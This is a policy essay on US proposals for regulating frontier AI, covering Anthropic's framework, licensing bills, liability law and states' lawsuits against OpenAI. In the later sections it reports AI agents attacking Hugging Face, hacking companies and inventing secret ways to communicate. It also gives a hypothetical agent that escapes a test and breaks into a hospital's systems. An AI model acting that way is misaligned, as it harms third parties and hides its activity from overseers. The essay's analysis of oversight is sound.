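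The most important safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Suppose government scientists conclude that a model could help someone make a pathogen, but a qualified evaluator with full access has concluded that it could not. The agency could not act on the danger itself and could only look for a fault in the company's paperwork or in the evaluator's qualifications, time or access. This would prevent an official from inventing a danger to punish a company, but it would also make the government depend on the judgment of an evaluator that the company may have picked. If a government body did the evaluation, its findings could trigger a remedy, so the safeguard's effect depends heavily on whether lawmakers build up the government's capacity to evaluate models.

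Anthropic wrote that lawmakers could mix and match the framework's remedies and safeguards. A legislature following it could let an agency order models off the market within days, or require the agency to persuade a judge first. The company's leaked draft bill of October 2026 took the second approach. Either way, the framework would leave compliant developers open to lawsuits and let states keep their own laws unless Congress passed a federal regime at least as strong.

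In a reply to Amodei's essay, Alex Amadori of ControlAI argued that restricting deployment is not enough and that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide. The framework is open to this objection. Risk reports would cover the dangers of models used inside the company, and the security rules would make theft harder, but none of the listed remedies would stop a training run.

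The second half of the framework is about limiting the damage if prevention fails. Anthropic wanted companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers who request dangerous sequences, and governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers. It also wanted the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws, each within a week. It expected AI's ability to find such flaws to spread well beyond the few developers the law would cover, so blocking one company's model would only partly help. It proposed much less for loss of control and described the work in that area as immature.

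### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The June proposals would let companies advance AI as fast as they could, provided that they tested the results. On September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies also had to improve their models more slowly, though he did not ask anyone to halt training. He believed that researchers could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if they had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

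Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, partly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a repository for open-source AI. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also acknowledged similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

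In the first of his plan's three steps, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access much like that of its own employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explained that they would examine the training process as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether the company was following its stated practices. This goes much further than the June framework, whose evaluators would read the company's reports, test its models and ask questions. Evaluators working inside the company are more likely to notice a problem that it has not written down.

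The next step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted the US government to consider issuing waivers. He thought companies should start setting standards voluntarily in the meantime, since legislation could take too long. He also thought embedded evaluators would help companies verify one another's promises.

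Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems improving themselves, which he compared to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. He thought this was barely possible. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States.

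Anthropic committed unilaterally to only the first step. The Associated Press reported that it promised the evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops. They could speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not suppress a finding because it was unfavorable. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

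Infobae correctly objected that Anthropic's promise on evaluators lets outsiders verify what the company does but does not slow it down. Any slowdown depends on competitors and governments. Anthropic has a reason for this condition, because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote the day before the essay appeared that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in this way. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and being ahead of its rivals would help it do so. The promise is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will accept scrutiny than that it will give up a lead.

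Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the embedded evaluators had started work by November. Mowshowitz wrote that AI companies were not giving the evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei now wanted to put embedded evaluators into federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. The last two would regulate how companies develop AI, which the June framework had largely avoided, as well as what they release. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

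## The case for licensing and approval before release

Supporters of licensing want to reverse the default in Anthropic's 2026 framework, so that a developer could release a model only after persuading someone else that it was safe enough.

### The burden of proof

Supporters of licensing argue mainly that some harms are permanent. A carmaker can repair faulty brakes and compensate the people they injured, but nobody can recall an engineered virus that is already spreading, or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When the Center for AI Policy (2025) released the second edition of its model bill, Green-Lowe argued that existing law let a company deploy any model, however dangerous. He thought it unreasonable to "bet the world's future" on every developer always being perfectly responsible. One careless company might cause a disaster even if its competitors behaved well.

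Supporters also do not want developers to judge the safety of their own systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the more moderate groups, raised this concern about a bill by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. ARI credited the bill for letting the government halt a deployment, but warned against leaving the first decision on deployment to companies with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems".

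Approval rules for drugs, new aircraft designs and nuclear reactors already put the burden of proof on the maker, and proposals for similar AI rules were fairly common in Washington in 2023. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of approval rules for frontier AI, Sam Altman told the Senate that OpenAI supported licensing requirements "common in safety-critical and other high-risk contexts". Jason Matheny, head of the RAND research institute, testified that "we need a licensing regime". The director of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

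Whether a review before release is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the harm it might prevent. As a rough calculation, it is worthwhile if p × q × H is greater than D, where p is the chance that the model would cause a disaster, q is the chance that the review would catch the danger, H is the cost of the disaster and D is the cost of holding the model back during the review. Suppose that the delay costs $500 million and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. A review that always caught the danger would be worthwhile if p was above 1 in 2,000. If the review caught the danger only one time in ten, p would have to be above 1 in 200. For a disaster costing $1 billion, about the threshold in SB 53's definition of catastrophe, even a perfect review would be worthwhile only if the disaster was more likely than not.

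These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest why the two sides talk past each other. Someone who expects moderate harms will think licensing costs far more than it's worth, while someone who thinks AI could kill everyone will think it's well worth the money. They could still argue usefully about q, since a review that catches nothing wastes money on either view.

### The first proposals

Anderljung and colleagues (2023) made a fairly cautious case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They would have reserved it for the highest-risk AI, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

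A government could require a license to deploy a model widely, which is closer to how governments regulate other high-risk industries. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that this would be enough for a model capable of great harm, because someone could steal or leak it before release. They suggested that governments might also need to license development.

Their condition is close to Amodei's later view that binding rules should wait until a risk is clearly defined. The two positions differ on whether outside testing and the power to block releases would be enough without a license.

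On September 8, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. They proposed that an independent oversight body license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. To get a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could audit applicants. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted developers to disclose their models' limitations and accuracy to users, so they saw disclosure as a supplement to licensing rather than a substitute for it.

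Safety advocates welcomed the senators' framework. Daniel Colson, who ran an AI policy group, said that licensing for training and deployment was among the group's three most important policy objectives, according to The Fashion Law's *As Governments Focus on AI, U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Framework*. CAIP gave its wholehearted support in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. But the senators' one-page plan listed the programs a company must have without saying how good they must be. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but CAIP produced one first.

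### One model's path through the CAIP permit process

CAIP's Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 was a complete bill that would have created an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, led by a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*.

The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers. Low-concern systems, initially those trained with less than 10^24 FLOP, faced no restrictions. Developers of medium-concern systems had to register their training plans and test for dangerous capabilities every month. High-concern systems, which needed permits, were those that had a capability that could pose a major security risk or were at or very near the frontier. The bill gave the agency a year to define an "extremely high-concern" tier and 30 months to write rules for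 deploying such systems.

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and expects it to be medium-concern. The company registers the location, the purpose and the most computing power it will use, and starts training. In the fourth month the model scores 83% on one of the tests named in the bill, above the limit of 80%, so the company has to stop training and report the result. The model is now high-concern, and the company needs four permits before it can finish and sell it.

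| Permit | What it covers | Some of what the agency considers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One collection of chips | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One planned system | Its maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe, a theory predicting how they will develop, a plan to halt if the theory is wrong, precautions against escape |
| Model weights | One set of weights | How the company will prevent theft and limit access, how dangerous the weights are |
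| Deployment | One final version, for a stated group of users | Evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", a plan to monitor it and shut it down, the risk that it could help with weapons or copy itself |

Three randomly chosen officials, whom the bill calls "AI judges", decide each application. They have 60 days and get help from private technical experts. They score the company's plans against criteria that the agency updates at least once a year, and they also consider the company's resources, abilities and reputation. They can ask for revisions or attach conditions, such as an outside audit, liability insurance or a limit on computing power.

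Suppose the judges let training resume on condition that an outside firm tests the company's security. When the model is finished, the company applies to sell it to businesses. A new panel refuses because the company has no good plan to stop customers from making the model more dangerous through further training. The company can appeal to a standing board, which may consider the whole case from the start, and then go to court. If it wins, the permit covers only that version and those customers. A substantially different model or group of users requires a new application.

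If each panel took its full 60 days and the company filed its applications one after another, the reviews would take 240 days, not counting appeals. The company could presumably save time by applying for the hardware and training permits together, but it could not apply early for the deployment permit, because that permit covers the finished model.

The penalties depended on whether a developer had applied for a permit. Training a model after the agency's refusal would carry 10 to 25 years in prison, while improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail. Mowshowitz disliked this incentive because a developer who expected a refusal would risk a shorter sentence by not applying.

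He also thought the appeals protected the wrong party. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. He argued that wrongly approving a system is worse when AI is dangerous, yet a company could keep contesting a refusal. Another reader, Jules Robins, pointed out that the bill balanced this by giving a second official legal standing to argue that the head of the agency was not being cautious enough.

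CAIP's 2025 edition, the one that relied on private auditors, was narrower. It exempted developers who spent less than $1 billion on training.

### Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal finally introduced a bill on September 29, 2025, that proposed a testing program instead of a license. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy set up the program within 90 days, covering any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department would run classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get around a model's safeguards, and give each developer a formal report on the risks.

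A developer would have to take part and give the department whatever it asked for, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting these duties. A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

But the bill doesn't set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. Even if the department concluded that a model could help someone build a weapon, a developer that had joined the program and handed over the required material could release the model the next day. The bill also gives the department no deadline for finishing its tests, so an official might delay a release by repeatedly asking for more information. The bill is meant to collect evidence for Congress rather than to create an approval system. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend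 permanent oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. It would also have to develop options, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

The bill is probably best understood as a way to postpone licensing until it is clear what to license. The delay partly addresses Amodei's worry about writing standards too early, and the bill would give officials far more information than a public system card does. However, the program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and Congress would not have to act on the department's recommendations.

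### Approval proposals in 2026

Most of the main federal proposals of 2026 would let officials stop a model without requiring the developer to get approval before release. One is the FRONTIER Act. Another is a draft that senators were negotiating in September, which would also impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two House proposals come closer to licensing.

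Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after following the agency's recommendations. Gottheimer said that voluntary testing could not replace this review, and that outside testers lacked the necessary capacity and security clearances.

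If the government misses its deadline, though, the developer may release the model. Approval is therefore required for at most 60 days, even if an overloaded agency hasn't finished its review. The review MeriTalk described also focuses on what people could do with a model. It would do less about the danger of a model acting on its own, which is the main fear of many groups that want a halt.

In September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a stricter plan called the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* added that a new agency would write and enforce safety rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report directly to it. Developers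 who knowingly deployed an "unauthorized system" would face criminal penalties, which implies that at least some systems would need authorization.

Republican leaders opposed both approaches. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up voluntary government access to new models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones resembling existing industry practice had passed. This opposition is a good reason to doubt that Congress will pass a licensing law soon, though it has little bearing on the merits of licensing.

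### Can anyone test for safety?

AI has no safety test equivalent to those in aviation and medicine, where regulators can calculate the load a wing must bear or compare patients who took a drug with patients who did not. CAIP's judges would have looked for evidence that a model was robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. Mowshowitz supported permits in principle but worried that a company could build an expensive model without knowing what score it needed. He wanted the system to rely more on fixed requirements and less on points.

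CAIP's answer was to let the agency write the criteria and revise them every year. Advocates can also reply that if nobody can show a model is safe, the developer should not release it. The bill comes close to this position for its top tier. The criteria for that tier would include whether the system had been mathematically proven to be aligned and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction. Mowshowitz thought that no system dangerous enough to be in that tier could currently pass, and he was content with that.

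This position is consistent, but it makes the license a ban on the most capable models, and advocates should defend it as a ban. The objection is weaker for less capable models, because a review can catch a model that readily helps testers plan an attack even if it can't prove that a model is safe. Tests for dangerous knowledge and hacking ability are imperfect, but Anthropic already relies on them for its safety policy.

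### Incumbents and slow agencies

Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff, so a licensing requirement may protect them from competitors. Altman's testimony suggests that a leading developer could accept one. CAIP tried to limit this kind of regulatory capture. Its proposal would bar senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after leaving, and would exclude anyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years from those posts. Research and open-source projects would pay no application fees.

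The 2025 edition's $1 billion floor goes further by exempting ordinary start-ups from the system. It helps much less if a company is trying to catch up with the leaders, because that company has to spend over $1 billion and then apply with a short record. The 2024 edition would have counted the company's reputation and resources in the scoring. Dropping that criterion would be fairer to newcomers, but the judges would then have to treat a company that had broken past promises like any other.

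Delay may be the more likely failure. Mowshowitz noticed that the bill itself allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet its 60-day deadline. One of his readers compared the proposed agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the reader blamed for killing nearly all American innovation in nuclear power. But the reader hoped for the same result in AI and objected only that the bill ignored other countries. France had built plenty of reactors without the American commission, and another country could likewise build the AI that the United States refused to license. A second reader thought that other governments would follow America's example.

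To reduce delay, CAIP proposed letting the agency hire quickly and pay up to 150% of normal federal salaries. It also proposed a fast-track form of less than two pages for specialized systems such as weather forecasters and fraud detectors. Someone with political experience whom Mowshowitz consulted thought the real mistake was creating a new agency, because an existing one could start sooner and already knew how to enforce rules. That objection doesn't apply to the proposals from Hawley and Blumenthal, who chose the Department of Energy, or Gottheimer, who chose the NSA.

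A deadline is harder to get right. If a missed deadline means approval, as in Gottheimer's bill, the most complicated models may get through because they take the longest to examine. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by paying for enough examiners, or by letting the agency extend a review when its tests have already found something worrying. They cannot remove it, and someone who thinks the harm would be irreversible has good reason to want a missed deadline to mean refusal.

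### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot trace the model's users, monitor what they do or shut the model down. Users can also strip out its safeguards with further training. Mowshowitz counted eight considerations for a deployment permit and thought an open-weight model would fail five of them.

CAIP avoided saying so outright. Its bill directed officials not to make automatic decisions about open models and to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing a dangerous model. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe denied that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users and wrote that regulators would have to apply the rules fairly to those projects.

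Mowshowitz's reading is more convincing. If a model is dangerous enough to need monitoring and an off switch, officials cannot sensibly approve a version that has neither. A licensing law would therefore probably ban the release of open weights above some level of capability, and defenders of open models are right to see it as a threat. Advocates can reply that the ban would apply only to high-concern models, but the frontier tier in the 2024 bill included models that were dangerous only because nobody yet understood them.

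Foreign open models are another problem, since a Chinese company would not apply to an American agency for approval. CAIP's permit for possessing weights would presumably have made it illegal to run a high-concern foreign model in the United States without permission, but that would be hard to enforce against anyone with a copy and enough chips.

### Permits as a political weapon

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called the 2024 bill "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career, and attacked it again in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, meaning government censorship before publication. Mowshowitz mostly dismissed Duffield's charge as what one would expect from Cato, but that does not address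 whether the charge is correct.

Mowshowitz took the danger of favoritism more seriously. Because the judges would consider an applicant's reputation, a company could meet every written requirement and still be refused a permit. He thought the government could use this discretion to shut out newcomers or Elon Musk. He also agreed with Chilson about one provision on rulemaking, which he wanted to delete. It would have let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected after changing a single threshold by 20%. Courts would also have had trouble weakening a rule that made the criteria stricter, because they would have needed clear and convincing evidence that weakening it posed no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

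The bill's random panels, appeals and Senate vote on the head of the agency make it harder for one official to punish one company. They offer less protection against its emergency powers, which would let the government suspend permits, seize model weights and stop frontier AI work altogether. Green-Lowe replied to Chilson that these powers would lapse after two months without presidential approval. That restrains an administrator but not a president, who, on Mowshowitz's reading, could declare an emergency lasting up to a year without Congress. Mowshowitz accepted this because he saw no other way to stop an AI system that was about to cause a disaster.

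Amodei's framework deals with the same fear by forbidding the agency to act on its own judgment of risk. A licensing system cannot include this safeguard without giving up much of its purpose, which is to have a public body decide. An agency with discretion could also be too lenient. Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and a permit office run by his appointees might refuse very little.

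## The case for liability

Someone hurt by an AI system can sue its developer no matter who is president, and without waiting for an agency to act. These lawsuits fall under tort law, which in the United States is largely common law, rules that state judges have built up case by case. Tort law already applies to AI companies, but advocates of liability want to make it stricter.

### What an injured person has to prove

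Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers, and patients die because doctors cannot open their records. Under negligence, the families have to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one didn't, such as cutting the test machines off from the internet. The developer can reply that no other company takes that precaution, but that is not a complete defense. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried them.

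The families would probably lose if the developer had taken every known precaution. This could easily happen with AI, because nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what people intend. Courts also tend to look for a missing precaution and seldom ask whether the company should have built the product at all.

Under strict liability, the families would not have to show carelessness. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already treats people who set off dynamite or keep pet tigers this way. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. Training frontier models fits the description fairly well, since only a few companies do it and nobody can yet promise to control the result. A court might still decide that developing software is not abnormally dangerous.

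Product liability falls between negligence and strict liability. A manufacturer can owe damages for a defective design or an inadequate warning, and lawyers often call this strict liability. But in many states the claimant has to show that a safer design was feasible, which is much like proving negligence. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

Judges and juries can add punitive damages to compensation, mainly to punish malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

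### Weil's argument for strict liability

Weil, who teaches at Touro University, came to AI from climate change law, according to *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). His argument resembles the one for taxing pollution. A developer collects the revenue from a model while people who never bought it bear much of the risk, so the developer will take more risks than it would if it had to pay for all the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argued that liability is the remedy that deals with this problem directly.

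Strict liability also does not require a regulator to know the right precautions. A licensing agency might have to decide whether a company should spend its next $100 million on protecting model weights or on more testing. Under strict liability the company decides, using what it knows about its own model, and pays if it gets the decision wrong. The company also has a reason to look for new precautions. A negligence rule gives it little reason to, because a court will rarely blame a company for omitting a step no one knew about.

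Making developers pay for the harm they cause is a good answer to Amodei's worry about writing standards too early, because liability does not depend on any particular test.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil faulted current law for requiring claimants to prove negligence and for making punitive damages too hard to get. He was highly confident in this description but called his remedies much more controversial. He wrote that most objections came from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals could pass. Some of his critics do take the danger seriously. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the 2023 paper on licensing, thought tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived.

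### When the harm is larger than the company

Even under strict liability, a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model carries a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm, meaning the chance multiplied by the damage, is $1 billion. If the developer can pay at most $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, its expected liability is only $50 million. It would lose money by spending $100 million on a precaution that eliminated the danger.

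Weil would make up the difference with punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose the same release also has a 1% chance of an accident like the hospital break-in, which the company could afford to compensate. The expected harm exceeds the expected liability by $950 million. To close that gap, a court would have to award $95 billion ($950 million divided by 1%) after the smaller accident, which is more than the company has.

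| | Chance | Payment | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, full damage | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Catastrophe, what the company can pay | 0.1% | $50 billion | $50 million |
| Punitive damages needed after the smaller accident | 1% | $95 billion | $950 million |
| Punitive damages the company can pay | 1% | $50 billion | $500 million |

Leaving aside compensation for the accident itself, the company can expect to pay at most $550 million for a risk that costs everyone else $1 billion. It would now buy the $100 million precaution but would still refuse a $700 million one, even though buying it would leave society better off.

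The award would also exceed the Supreme Court's limit. If the hospital's patients and their families received $1 billion in compensation, punitive damages of $95 billion would be 95 times as much. The company might not have acted maliciously or recklessly, so courts or legislatures would have to change the purpose of punitive damages. Weil suggested putting part of the money into an AI safety fund to avoid giving the claimants a windfall.

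Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without reducing the chance of a catastrophe. Weil acknowledged this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk. In the hospital case, keeping agents inside their test environment would reduce both risks. If a chatbot had recommended the wrong dose of a drug, the developer could fix the problem with a better medical filter, so a court would have no reason to add damages for a possible catastrophe.

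### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would increase the amount a company could pay. In the example, the developer would face the full $1 billion in expected cost if it could pay about $91 billion after either event, so it would need about $41 billion of cover on top of its own money. If insurers knew the true odds, they would charge roughly $450 million for this, plus their expenses and profit. A developer that halved both risks would halve the premium, and would save that money before any accident happened.

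Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed compulsory insurance for both training and deployment. Covering training matters because the hospital break-in happened during a test. By February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk by Weil, he wanted the required coverage to increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

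Probably no one would sell $41 billion of cover. American nuclear plants, which federal law requires to carry insurance, together have roughly $16 billion available for an accident. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there has never been an AI catastrophe. A flaw in one widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so lawmakers would also have to change that rule.

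If no insurer will cover a model, compulsory insurance becomes a ban on releasing it. Some advocates would welcome this because they think nobody should release an uninsurable model. But insurers may refuse simply because they have never seen such a risk. The government could sell the cover, but then officials would have to estimate how dangerous each model was to set its premium, and Weil's scheme would lose some of its advantage over licensing.

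### Bills to extend liability

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects. This would settle whether software is a product, but claimants would still have to identify a fault in the model. A similar Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, would also make a business that deploys someone else's model liable as if it were the developer if it substantially changed the model, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the model contrary to the warranty.

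Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would put more liability on developers, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The 2025 Rhode Island bill came closest to his proposal. Broadly, it would have made a developer strictly liable when its model injured a non-user, if a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. Under that bill, the families in the hospital example could win by showing that a human hacker would have been liable for the same break-in.

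### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Other bills would protect developers from lawsuits if they disclosed more. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer that published a description of its model and the instructions governing the model's behavior would generally be immune from suits over the model's errors, unless it had acted recklessly or worse. The professional would still be responsible for checking the answers. Doctors and lawyers usually carry malpractice insurance, so an injured client could probably still sue someone able to pay.

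The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, proposed limits on developers' liability for catastrophes. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train. It defined a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report.

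A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The agency did not have to find the models safe.

Under this bill, a developer would have been better protected after a larger disaster. If terrorists used a careless developer's model to kill 60 people, the families could have sued for negligence, but if the attack killed 100, they would have had to prove recklessness or intent. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter in cases about highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove when AI was involved. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible".

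OpenAI supported the liability shield in SB 3444, saying the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A better argument for a shield is that a company facing unlimited damages may hold back useful products that no insurer will cover. Congress has limited the liability of nuclear plant operators partly for this reason, but it requires them to fund compensation for victims. SB 3444 created no such fund, so victims would have borne the loss.

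Anthropic opposed the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because the bill did not shield reckless developers or apply to smaller harms. Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability when a model causes a child's death, physical injury or severe emotional distress.

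The shield never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official bill history, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. By then OpenAI seemed to be changing its position as the politics of AI regulation shifted, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. Both companies endorsed another bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

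SB 315 does little for victims, who cannot sue a company merely for breaking the law and would have to rely on ordinary tort law. Only the state attorney general can enforce SB 315, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### Anthropic's position

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic wrote that complying with a federal safety law should not by itself give a company immunity, a safe harbor or a presumption against liability under state law. Otherwise a developer might argue in court that it could not have been careless, because it had done everything regulators required. Anthropic also wrote that Congress should leave common-law claims alone even if it overrides state laws on testing or reporting.

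Anthropic kept to this position in October. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the company's leaked draft bill preserved state common law on liability. He added that the bill's high thresholds for catastrophic risk did not free companies from liability for lesser harms.

All of this protects existing law without strengthening it. The framework does not call for strict liability, compulsory insurance or larger punitive damages, so most victims would still have to prove negligence. But the framework would give them better evidence. If a developer released a model after an independent evaluator had published a warning that the developer's risk estimate was too low, a jury might well call that careless. For that reason, the developer's lawyers might advise it to put as little as possible in its risk reports.

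### The states' suits against OpenAI

Several states have tried to use existing law to make OpenAI change how it builds its models. Florida sued first, in June 2026. Its complaint included two counts each of negligence and product liability, four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*.

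OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, state attorneys general warned in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States". They demanded that the company immediately stop internal tests that pushed models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them safely, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*.

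In October eight attorneys general, seven Republicans and one Democrat, sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Much of their case was about chatbots harming children and misleading parents. But the Kansas complaint also described agents hacking into companies and inventing secret ways to communicate, and another complaint alleged "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reported. Arkansas and some other states asked for a halt to testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards were in place, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. The states also wanted to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could show they were aligned with human values, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI*.

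California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. The attorney general's office said the Hugging Face attack had lasted more than two days and was one of at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. OpenAI may still be held responsible for a problem common to the whole industry, as the tugboat owners were.

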